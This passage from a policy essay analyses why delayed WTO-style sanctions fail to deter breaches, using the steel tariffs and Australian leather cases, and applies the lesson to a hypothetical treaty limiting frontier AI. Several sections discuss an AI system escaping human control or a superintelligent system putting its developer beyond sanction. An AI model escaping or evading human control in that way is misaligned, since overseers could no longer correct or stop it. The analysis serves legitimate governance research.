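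100 × (1 − e^(−0.05 × 4)) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 363

The sanctions cost it nothing.

Raising the sanction would not deter the breach. Suppose the threatened retaliation were $1 billion a year instead of $100 million. The government would be more likely to give up the measure at the end of the fourth year, but it would keep the $363 million either way, so the larger threat would not have affected its decision to break the rule. Brewster concludes that formal WTO sanctions cannot deter a breach at all.

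Delay also helps a government that never intends to comply. Retaliation that cost it $100 million a year forever would have a present value of $2 billion if it started at once, but only about $1.64 billion if it started in four years. The Cato Institute calls the effect of slow cases a "free pass" lasting three years or more.

### The American steel tariffs

On March 5, 2002, President George W. Bush ordered tariffs of up to 30 percent on a wide range of imported steel. He imposed them as a safeguard, a temporary trade barrier that WTO rules allow when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The Office of the US Trade Representative said at the time that the tariffs would last three years.

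The European Union requested consultations two days later, and seven other governments eventually brought complaints. According to USTR's *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, the tariffs took effect on March 20, 2002, and the panel published its report against them on July 11, 2003. The United States appealed in August and lost on November 10. Bush ended the tariffs on December 4, effective the next day. The DSB adopted the ruling on December 10.

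The EU had planned to retaliate with duties of about $2.2 billion from December 15, the German broadcaster DW reported in *U.S. Avoids Trade War with EU by Ending Steel Tariffs* (2003). It dropped the plan, and the United States owed nothing for the steel tariffs, which had lasted more than 20 months and, according to the EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, had cut European steel exports by about 15 percent.

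The outcome matched a hit-and-run breach, but there is no proof that Bush planned one. He had intended the tariffs to last until 2005, so he lost more than a year of them. In the order ending them, *Proclamation 7741* (2003), he cited "changed economic circumstances" and did not mention the WTO. American companies that used steel, such as carmakers, had also complained about higher prices. But the timing suggests that the EU's threatened duties mattered. The EU had aimed them at products such as orange juice, from states that Bush would need in the 2004 election.

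The government also had plenty of warning. After the panel's first ruling in May, Hufbauer and Goodrich wrote in *Next Move in Steel* (2003) that the Appellate Body was "all but certain" to confirm it, probably by December. A defendant that can predict the end of a case that accurately can keep its measure in place until almost the last day.

### An escape clause nobody designed

The EU could threaten retaliation so quickly only because Bush had called the tariffs a safeguard. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards lets injured governments respond to an illegal safeguard without going through the rest of the dispute procedure. In an earlier case over wheat gluten, the EU put duties on American corn gluten five days after the DSB adopted the ruling.

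Brewster points out that the United States could have kept the steel tariffs longer by breaking the rules without claiming a safeguard. It would then have had a grace period, a compliance panel and probably another appeal, which would have added almost two years, based on average durations at the time. Claiming a safeguard also did little for America's reputation, since most other governments rejected the claim from the start.

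Brewster compares the two routes. To use a safeguard lawfully, a government must show that rising imports are causing or threatening serious injury. It has to relax the barrier over time and normally remove it after four years, or eight with an extension. If imports have risen in absolute terms, other governments must wait three years before retaliating against a lawful safeguard.

A government that breaks a rule and litigates does not have to show any injury or relax its measure. It can keep the measure in place until the case ends, and no other government may lawfully respond before then, even if the case takes more than three years. The unlawful route is therefore open to more governments than the lawful one, and sometimes on better terms.

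Bown (2002) asked why governments break trade rules when they have legal ways to raise protection, and noted that economists couldn't convincingly explain why the threat of retaliation didn't stop these governments. Comparing violations with safeguards, one of the legal options, suggests part of the answer.

An AI agreement could have the same problem if it offered a lawful exemption, such as permission to exceed a training limit. If applying were demanding and the penalty for exceeding the limit without permission came years later, a government in a hurry would have little reason to apply.

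### Why the violator has little reason to settle

The remedy gap also affects disputes that never reach a ruling. In an ordinary American lawsuit, a defendant who expects to lose will usually pay to settle, because a trial would cost more. At the WTO, a violator that settles early gives up benefits it could have kept. In the $100 million example, a violator that stopped after one year would lose three more years of benefits, worth about $279 million at that point, and would avoid no sanctions by doing so.

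Brewster therefore expects the injured government to have to offer the violator something to stop, either a direct payment or a compromise that leaves part of the measure in place. Both are hard to defend at home. Legal fees do little to deter violations. Outside lawyers can easily cost a complaining government more than half a million dollars, but a rich defendant can use its own staff.

Complainants win about 80 percent of cases before the Appellate Body, and the ability to delay compliance without penalty may explain why. Brewster argues that it leads defendants to keep fighting cases they expect to lose. Her example is "zeroing", an American method of calculating antidumping duties that the United States kept defending after the Appellate Body had ruled against it several times. Some scholars instead see the win rate as evidence that the judges favor free trade. The rate is consistent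 with Brewster's explanation but doesn't prove it, since complainants who choose their cases carefully would also win often.

### How large a sanction would have to be

If a treaty sanctioned violators even after they had complied, the size of the sanction would matter. Brewster notes that a sanction equal to what a government is still gaining from a breach is enough to make it stop, but deterring the breach takes a sanction equal to everything the government would gain over the life of the measure, or more if the sanction is uncertain. Deterrence therefore usually requires a much larger sanction.

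The sanction also has to matter to the people who decide whether to break the rule. Brewster argues that governments look less far ahead than companies because the leaders who benefit from a breach may be gone when the penalty arrives. The problem is worst in democracies, where elections regularly bring in new leaders. An autocrat may expect to rule for ten years or more but cannot be sure of it.

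A simple condition combines these points. A sanction deters if

p × e^(−(r+h)T) × S ≥ B

B is the government's gain from the breach, and S is the size of the sanction when it arrives. The sanction has probability p of being imposed, after a delay of T years. The discount rate is r, and h is the chance in each year of the delay that the government leaves office.

This example uses p = 0.8, r = 0.05, h = 0.15 and a delay of 6.5 years, about the time from the formation of the panel to authorized retaliation in Brazil's cotton case. Discounting reduces the value of each dollar of the sanction to 72 cents. The government has a 38 percent chance of still being in office, which lowers the value to 27 cents. The chance that no sanction comes lowers it to 22 cents, so the sanction must be about 4.6 times the gain. If it arrived after three months, each dollar would count for 76 cents and a sanction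 of about 1.3 times the gain would be enough.

The table gives the required sanction as a multiple of the gain, with p and r unchanged.

| Delay before the sanction | No risk of losing office (h = 0) | Low risk (h = 0.05) | Higher risk (h = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 4.5 years | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 6.5 years | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 15 years, as in the Airbus case | 2.6 | 5.6 | 25.1 |

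A government's chance of staying in office hardly matters when a sanction arrives after three months, but it matters more than the discount rate when the delay is 6.5 years. In this example, cutting the delay to three months would lower the multiple from 4.6 to 1.3, while making the 6.5-year sanction certain would lower it only to 3.7.

The formula is simplified and its inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured h for the governments most likely to race for advanced AI, or knows what p would be under a treaty that does not exist. The formula also treats the gain as a single sum received at the start and assumes that leaders don't care what happens after they leave office. Many do care, if only because their party hopes to return to power, so a late sanction would be more effective than the table indicates.

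Other simplifications make late sanctions look more effective than they are. The formula uses a constant risk of losing office, but a second-term American president must leave within four years. If that president cared only about consequences before leaving office, no sanction due in 6.5 years would be large enough to deter a violation. The formula also assumes that the sanction can still hurt the violator when it arrives, which would be false if the new capability had made the violator immune to it.

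The DSU caps retaliation at the victim's trade losses, which may be much smaller than the violator's gain. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that a punishment deters a breach only if it hurts the violator at least as much as the breach would benefit it, regardless of how much the victim loses.

### What a good compliance record can show

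Governments obey most WTO rulings, but the compliance rate measures only what they do at the end of a case. A government that commits a hit-and-run breach counts as compliant even though it broke the rule without penalty while the case ran. A high compliance rate therefore doesn't show that the remedies work.

Downs and colleagues raise a broader doubt in their reply to what they call the managerial school, scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement. These scholars blamed breaches on vague wording, weak administration or changed conditions, and recommended advice and openness over punishment.

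Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She goes to 15 concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't considered that her own orchestras may now play easier pieces.

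Governments tend to avoid treaties they expect to break. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to behave very differently from how they would without it. In their model of two countries with 100 percent tariffs, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the promised cuts get larger. At a 5 percent interest rate, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment can't protect a cut larger than about 37 percent.

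Their historical evidence is suggestive. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and several of its members cheated. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced.

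The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are awkward for this view, because they were deep and had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues suggest that they may look deeper than they were because the Soviet system was collapsing. That explanation is weaker for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. So states can sometimes make large changes without a threat of sanctions, at least when both sides have come to want the change.

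A strict AI agreement, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would be deep in this sense because the leading developers would have to give up work they are eager to do. The WTO's record on tariffs and subsidies is weak evidence that governments would comply with such an agreement.

### Reputation and informal sanctions

The strongest reason to doubt that formal sanctions matter so much is that trade rules worked for decades almost without them. Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, note that average tariffs in rich countries fell from nearly 50 percent in 1947 to about 5 percent by the end of the GATT, even though any government could veto sanctions against itself. They know of no case in which a country flagrantly raised a tariff above its agreed ceiling and refused to lower it.

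They attribute part of this to domestic politics. Once a country opens its market, industries that relied on protection shrink and their owners invest elsewhere. After a few years, fewer people have a reason to lobby for the old barriers, and companies that depend on cheap imports lobby against them.

An AI limit probably would not get easier to keep in the same way. Researchers might move to other work, but chips and training methods would probably keep improving, so a forbidden training run would get cheaper each year and the temptation to break the treaty could grow.

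Reputation is another part of their explanation. Trade negotiations rarely stop, so a government that breaks its word soon has to ask the same partners for something else. The damage may also spread to talks about security or other matters. Schwartz and Sykes think the old GATT panels were valuable mainly because they let everyone know which governments had broken the rules.

Brewster accepts that reputation matters but thinks its effect is greatest too late to close the remedy gap. A complaint alone does little damage to a government's reputation, since the accused government may turn out to be right. Losing a case does more, but governments often litigate in good faith, and one that complies after losing can still be seen as a good partner. The most damage comes from refusing to obey a final ruling, which a hit-and-run violator never does. Others may suspect it of dragging out the case,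 but they can't easily tell deliberate delay from a complicated dispute.

For AI, the damage to a government's reputation would depend largely on how quickly other governments learned of a breach and how clear it was. If inspectors caught a government running a secret data center, its reputation could suffer at once. If the dispute were over how to count the operations in a training run, the government could more easily claim an honest mistake.

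Governments can also punish one another informally, for example by cooling diplomatic relations, cutting foreign aid or refusing to share intelligence. These measures need no ruling and can begin immediately, which shortens T in the formula. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement may be decentralized, with each state acting on its own. Schwartz and Sykes make a related point, that publishing a list of targets in advance gets the threatened exporters to lobby against the breach, and the steel case gives this some support.

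But informal sanctions work best for powerful countries. Brewster adds that they aren't necessarily tied to the law, because a large country can use them to punish legal conduct or to scare a small one out of filing a complaint. The WTO's members deliberately restricted trade-related informal sanctions, which were among the most powerful. An AI treaty that copied this restriction along with the delay would weaken the main substitute for formal sanctions.

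### The case for allowing some breaches

Schwartz and Sykes also question whether the system should try to prevent every breach. They treat WTO agreements as contracts among politicians who cannot foresee every change in their economies or domestic politics. If keeping a promise comes to hurt one side more than it helps the other, both can gain from what economists call an efficient breach, in which the first side breaks the promise and compensates the other.

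If a government gains $100 million from a breach that costs its partner $60 million, it can pay the $60 million and still be $40 million ahead. A penalty of $200 million would prevent the breach, and that $40 million net gain would be lost. Schwartz and Sykes argue that the WTO's founders created its sanctions partly to reduce penalties, because American retaliation in the last years of the GATT had become excessive. Arbitrators now limit the amount of retaliation.

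In *Ubi Remedium, Ibi Ius at the WTO*, Trachtman (2005) has some sympathy with this view. Trade law, unlike the law against genocide or torture, need not require compliance at any cost. But the argument depends on the violator paying for the harm, and Trachtman objects that ignoring losses from before the deadline artificially reduces the incentive to comply. If the numbers in the example were reversed, so that the government gained $60 million a year and its partner lost $100 million, the breach would be wasteful and full compensation would prevent it. Under the DSU, the government could continue for four years without paying, and the two countries together would lose $160 million.

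Schwartz and Sykes acknowledge that the violator pays nothing for this period, but they expect reputation, domestic politics and the fear of unilateral retaliation to prevent most inefficient breaches. In *Remedies in the WTO* (2007), Bagwell finds a theoretical case for retaliation greater than the harm when the violation is serious, but doubts that anyone could measure the right amount. He thinks the present system probably works well overall, even if it allows some inefficient breaches.

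That is a reasonable judgment about tariffs, where a mistake costs money and governments can correct it later. It is much harder to apply to a training run that might produce a decisive AI capability. Schwartz and Sykes themselves say that if breaking a particular promise is always inefficient, the better rule is probably to forbid breaking it unless the other side consents, and to threaten a punishment so severe that no one would choose to accept it. Whether AI limits are promises of that kind depends on how dangerous the forbidden systems are. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could still prefer to let governments break the limits in exchange for compensation.

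## Why a decisive AI capability defeats a late sanction

A late sanction is a poor deterrent even against an illegal tariff. It deters much less if the breach takes months instead of years, if ending the breach does not reverse its effects, or if the violator has become too powerful to punish.

### Months against years

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The estimate is a year old and comes from an institute that wants a halt to frontier development, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also thinks that the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that safety would require.

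OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Suppose a government filed a WTO-style complaint in December 2026 and everyone met every deadline. The appeal ruling would come in February 2028, a month before OpenAI's target. The loser's grace period would run until May 2029, and the winner could retaliate that July. At the pace of disputes begun in the late 2000s, the compliance ruling would come in mid-2031, and arbitrators would still have to set the amount of retaliation.

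Automated AI research could speed up all later AI development. Scher and colleagues think AI systems doing AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for legal limits on how fast this happens. Under his plan, a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

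The table compares these intervals with steps of roughly similar length in a WTO dispute.

| AI development | Time | Step in a WTO dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps with research | 60 to 90 days | Choosing the panel members (99 days on average in 2015–2018) |
| American lead over the nearest Chinese company (Scher and colleagues) | About 6 months | Writing the panel report, if the panel is on time |
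| December 2026 to OpenAI's target for an automated researcher | About 15 months | The loser's grace period, as a guideline |
| Automated AI research to substantially superhuman AI (Scher and colleagues) | Months to a few years | Panel and appeal (about 2 years for disputes begun in 2005–2009) |

The AI figures are much less certain than the WTO ones. OpenAI's date is a target for its own work, and the company expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than the growth in its researchers' use of AI. Its follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found in November that its agents still performed unevenly. Even if OpenAI met its target three years late, in March 2031, a complaint filed today might not have produced a compliance ruling by then.

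Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A fully contested WTO case can easily take longer than that.

The delay would also hurt governments that kept the agreement. If an AI treaty, like the DSU, held them to their commitments while the case ran, a rival six months behind would have to keep its training runs under the limit for years while the violator pulled further ahead.

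### What compliance cannot undo

When a government abolishes a tariff, trade can resume, at least for exporters that stayed in business in the meantime, but deleting a forbidden AI model restores much less.

Training produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers also learn which methods work, and they keep that knowledge even if they delete the weights. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what developers can achieve with a given amount of computation, which is why their draft treaty restricts some research as well as training. A government that did the forbidden research and then complied could later train an equally capable model with less computation, perhaps too little for inspectors to notice.

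Weights also spread. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and keep a copy, and a ruling against the developer's government would not recover those copies. Thieves can spread them too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies generally reached only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined operations of well-resourced governments. They concluded that companies could not prevent theft by states. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of another developer's model, a technique called distillation.

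Permanent benefits make a breach more tempting. In the earlier example, a measure worth $100 million a year brought the government about $363 million over four years, and the benefits stopped when it complied. If half the annual benefit continued forever after compliance, the total would be about $1.18 billion. Even if a tribunal made the government hand over everything it had gained during the case, the government would keep more than two-thirds of that total.

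Deletion still has some value if inspectors control the chips, because the government would have to train the model again to get it back, which would give the inspectors another chance to catch it. But the inspectors would have to be sure that no copy remained, and model weights are much easier to hide than a data center.

A remedy designed to make a government stop what it is doing would be useless if an AI system escaped human control and the government could no longer stop it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, single out this danger because it would be both global and irreversible.

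### A violator beyond reach

A country that imposes an illegal tariff remains vulnerable to other countries' tariffs, so a late sanction can still hurt it. A decisive AI capability might remove that vulnerability. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined even rivals' nuclear deterrents. A government that no longer feared nuclear retaliation would have little reason to fear tariffs. A late sanction would also fail if the violator's system had caused a catastrophe that left nobody to impose or bear it.

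Let q be the chance, as the government sees it when deciding whether to break the rule, that it will be beyond reach when the sanction falls due. The condition for deterrence becomes

p × (1 − q) × e^(−(r+h)T) × S ≥ B

where p is now the probability that the sanction comes if the violator is still within reach. With the inputs used earlier for a delay of 6.5 years, the sanction had to be about 4.6 times the gain. If q is 0.5, it must be about 9.2 times the gain. If q is 0.9, it must be about 46 times the gain, and if q is 0.99, about 460 times. As q approaches 1, the required sanction grows without limit, and at 1 no sanction is large enough.

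The value of q rises with the delay, because a violator with more time is more likely to succeed. The next table is based on the assumption that the violator has a constant chance of escaping of about 30 percent a year, which makes q equal 0.9 after 6.5 years. The other inputs are unchanged.

| Delay before the sanction | Chance that the violator is beyond reach | Required sanction, as a multiple of the gain |
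|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 51% | 3.8 |
| 4.5 years | 80% | 15 |
| 6.5 years | 90% | 46 |

A real project would probably have little chance of escaping sanctions at first and a much greater chance as it neared success. For a government that was already close, even a two-year delay could be far too long.

Nobody knows the true value of q, but deterrence depends on what the government believes. One that is confident enough to race will probably put q high, and the same confidence increases the gain it expects. The sanction would then fall mainly on governments whose projects had failed or only partly succeeded. A government unsure of success would have to take that cost into account, but the sanction would do nothing to make success less attractive. (A leader who succeeded might also stay in office longer, which would lower h, but by then the sanction would no longer matter.)

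Larger sanctions soon reach a limit. By restricting trade, other countries can take away at most what the violator gains from trading with them, and the DSU sets a lower limit, equal to the complainant's own losses. With a multiple of 46, deterring a breach worth just $1 billion would take a sanction that cost the violator $46 billion. By comparison, the Airbus ruling allowed tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of goods.

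The value of a decisive AI capability has no comparable limit, especially for a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs in that case. They imagine an American government on the verge of building superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds the system. A trade sanction could hardly change that decision, because the government is choosing the smaller of two risks of destruction.

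### How decisive a lead would be

This argument is much weaker if AI cannot deliver a decisive advantage, or delivers one only slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a single step, such as from level 29 to 30, might not be decisive. The leader might need a very large lead, which theft and distillation would make hard to keep. They also cite work by Ding and Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit the production of those weapons.

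Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual gains are unlikely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would see it coming and could intervene, and the technology would spread across borders before anyone got far ahead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who take the danger of superintelligence very seriously, also list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from keeping the lead.

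The main reply is that AI could improve itself so fast that a small lead became a large one before rivals could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible but uncertain, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. They think such speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems. That wouldn't make a late sanction more effective, because a violator that had lost control could also be beyond the reach of sanctions.

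If q were only 0.2, the sanction would need to be about 5.7 times the gain, not much more than for a tariff. A country with a modest commercial or military lead would still need foreign customers and suppliers, so retaliation could hurt it.

But a government that doubted it could gain a decisive advantage would also have less reason to race. Late sanctions would therefore work best on the governments that least needed deterring, and worst on those convinced, rightly or wrongly, that they could gain the advantage.

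### When the fear of losing control is enough

Some researchers think governments would need little enforcement because racing is so dangerous for the racers themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that advocates of racing make: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

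They find that a race would be extremely dangerous even for the likely winner. Its rivals would have reason to attack before it finished. The winner might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat the world's armies. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power at home, perhaps enough to end democracy.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first payoff table, by contrast, a state does best by racing alone.

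With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. A sanction that took half a point off a racer's payoff would lower that threshold to about 6 percent, which would help a little. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification doesn't have to be close to perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better for both states than a race. They also expect that the huge data centers involved would be hard to hide, and suggest that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much smaller training runs.

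The weakness is that the result follows mostly from the numbers assumed. In the example where the American government is on the verge of superintelligence, it sees an 80 percent chance that China will hold back, far more than one in nine, yet it still builds because it puts the danger of its own project at only 10 percent. So the conclusion depends on how dangerous governments believe racing to be.

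Roussel and colleagues make this the central variable in their model. Two states each choose once whether to pause or race. Racing increases a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1 point, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Both states lose C points in a catastrophe, so a C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

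For two evenly matched states, the model gives these conditions for pausing:

If the rival pauses: C ≥ ½ × W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) − 1

If the rival races: C ≥ ½ × sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e^b − 1) − 1

Here the winner's advantage, W, is 1, and the chance that a racer's win is safe, s, is 0.85. The boost from racing, b, is (1 − s) divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. When that measure is low, at 0.1, b is 1.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

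Below 1.6, both states race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each state is less sure that racing would bring victory.

The state that is behind is harder to restrain than the leader. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both states choose the same strategy, it will join a mutual pause once C reaches 0.4, but the laggard will join only once C reaches 2.8. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Enforcement may therefore matter most for the laggard.

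Adding a sanction to the model shows the problem with late enforcement. Suppose the states are evenly matched, uncertainty is low and C is 1. If its rival pauses, a state expects about 0.57 points from racing and 0.50 from pausing, so an immediate and certain penalty of about 0.07 would be enough to make it pause. But a state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time. If winning puts it beyond the reach of sanctions, because it dominates its rival or has caused a catastrophe, the penalty can affect it only in the other 18 percent of cases and so must be about 0.4. Adding the delay and uncertainty from the cotton example raises the required penalty to about 1.8, almost twice the value of a safe win.

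Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple. It has two players and one decision, and the race ends when either succeeds. They expect that adding more countries would make restraint harder. They also mention that the American election cycle could lead a government to put short-term interests ahead of the country's long-term ones. The model assumes that a state that pauses can still win, which probably makes pausing look too attractive. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory. That assumption may suit a temporary pause, but a permanent ban would offer no such chance.

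Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the government safety institutes founded soon afterwards, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government fears a catastrophe more than it fears losing to a rival.

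However, the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. If governments reason this way, they may all keep racing even though they dislike it.

Where fear of losing control does restrain governments, they most need quick and reliable evidence that their rivals are holding back too, and a ruling several years later would add little.

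### Slowing a race with a threat

A threatened sanction could slow a race even if it fails to prevent one. Even before a ruling, investors and suppliers who expect a country to lose export markets may become less willing to finance its data centers. Scher and colleagues include economic sanctions among the standard tools for persuading reluctant countries to join an AI agreement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI progress would give risk prevention time to catch up, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

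There seems to be no direct evidence of how much delay the threat of trade sanctions would bring, but there are estimates for a more direct restriction. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested Amodei's proposed wait in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept working with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one. A trade threat that left laboratories free to keep working might achieve even less.

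Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly conclude that deterrence by sabotage might hold back the largest projects for a while, but that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers make progress without huge data centers.

A late sanction could also encourage a government to hurry. If it expects retaliation in four years and believes that success would protect it, it has a reason to finish in three. Announcing a larger sanction with the same delay would strengthen that reason, unless the sanction were large enough to make the government give up. A sanction that hurt the government during the project would be less likely to make it hurry.

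### AI breaches that a late remedy could handle

Most breaches of an AI agreement would not create a decisive capability. For example, a treaty might promise foreign companies fair access to a country's AI market if they met common safety standards. If a government kept favoring its own companies, the foreign companies would lose sales gradually and could start selling again when the government complied. That would be an ordinary trade dispute, and a WTO-style remedy would work about as well as WTO remedies do now.

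The next table sorts possible breaches by how much a government could undo by complying late. The limits on chips and training come from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

| Breach | What late compliance could restore | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting out foreign AI services that meet the agreed standards | Access to the market | Past losses, and perhaps a stronger domestic industry |
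| Failing to report chips or training runs | Most of the missing information | Doubt about what happened in the meantime |
| Keeping more than 16 top-end chips outside monitored facilities | The inspectors' ability to monitor the chips | Any models or research the chips produced |
| Training a model above the limit | Deletion of the known copies | Methods, research results and hidden copies |
| Publishing the weights of a forbidden model | Very little | Copies held by anyone who downloaded them |
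| Losing control of a superintelligent system | Nothing | The system and the damage it causes |

The WTO model suits the first row well and many cases in the second. The remedy gap would still let some violators profit, but the losses would mostly be financial. Governments might accept those losses in exchange for a careful procedure and protection against unfair sanctions.

There is also a case for dealing with different AI risks in separate agreements. Katzke and Futerman consider a treaty on all AI development infeasible because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They would limit a superintelligence treaty to frontier general-purpose systems and deal with technologies such as autonomous drones elsewhere. Each agreement could then have a remedy suited to the breaches it covers.

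Reporting rules are harder to place than the table suggests. A report may be late because of a clerical failure or because someone is hiding a forbidden training run, and inspectors often can't tell which until they have the information. Some reports are also useful only if they arrive promptly. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If a government failed to report an escaped system, a ruling against it three years later would be of little use. A treaty could leave a missing report to the slow procedure if inspectors had the right to visit the site in the meantime and check for a more serious violation.

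## Making the violator pay for past harm

If a government had to pay for the whole period of its breach, it could no longer count on the years without penalty that make a hit-and-run breach attractive. In the one clear WTO precedent, from January 2000, a panel told Australia to recover an entire illegal grant from a leather company, although neither side in the dispute had asked for that.

### The Australian leather case

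Howe and Company was Australia's only producer of car leather. In October 1996, the United States complained about two export subsidy programs that covered its products, and Australia agreed to exclude car leather from both programs starting in April 1997. Three weeks before that date, it replaced them with a A$30 million grant to Howe, tied to sales targets that Howe could meet only by exporting.

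WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exports. A panel ruled against the grant in May 1999 and gave Australia 90 days to withdraw it, but Howe already had the money. On September 14, Howe paid back A$8.065 million, which Australia had calculated as the share of the grant that applied to the remaining months of the sales targets. The same day, Australia lent Howe's parent company A$13.65 million on easy terms. The loan covered the repayment, and the remainder, invested at an ordinary rate of return, would grow enough to pay off the loan.

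The United States took the matter back to the same three panelists. Both governments agreed that the remedy should only look forward, but they disagreed about how much of the grant applied to the future. The panelists rejected this approach. WTO's *Australia* (2000) concluded that taking back any part of a past payment is already retrospective, so there was no reason to stop at a part. The agreement on subsidies tells a government to "withdraw the subsidy", and the ordinary meaning of "withdraw" includes taking something back, while the DSU tells a government only to bring a measure into conformity. If the remedy only looked forward, they reasoned, a government that paid out an export subsidy before the ruling would receive "full absolution". They ordered repayment in full and found that, because of the loan, Howe had so far repaid nothing.

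Even this order fell well short of reparation. The panelists refused to add interest, so Howe would have kept the use of A$30 million for roughly two years, a benefit worth about A$3 million at 5 percent a year. The money would also have gone to the Australian treasury rather than to Howe's American competitors.

The two governments had promised not to appeal, and the DSB adopted the report on February 11, 2000. Several members objected that the panel had gone further than the complainant wanted, and Canada called the ruling an aberration that should set no precedent. Later complainants have not relied on the ruling. When compliance panels examined Brazilian and Canadian aircraft subsidies later that year, neither government asked for repayment and the panels did not order any. Governments that challenge subsidies usually pay some themselves, which probably explains why they have not sought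 repayment.

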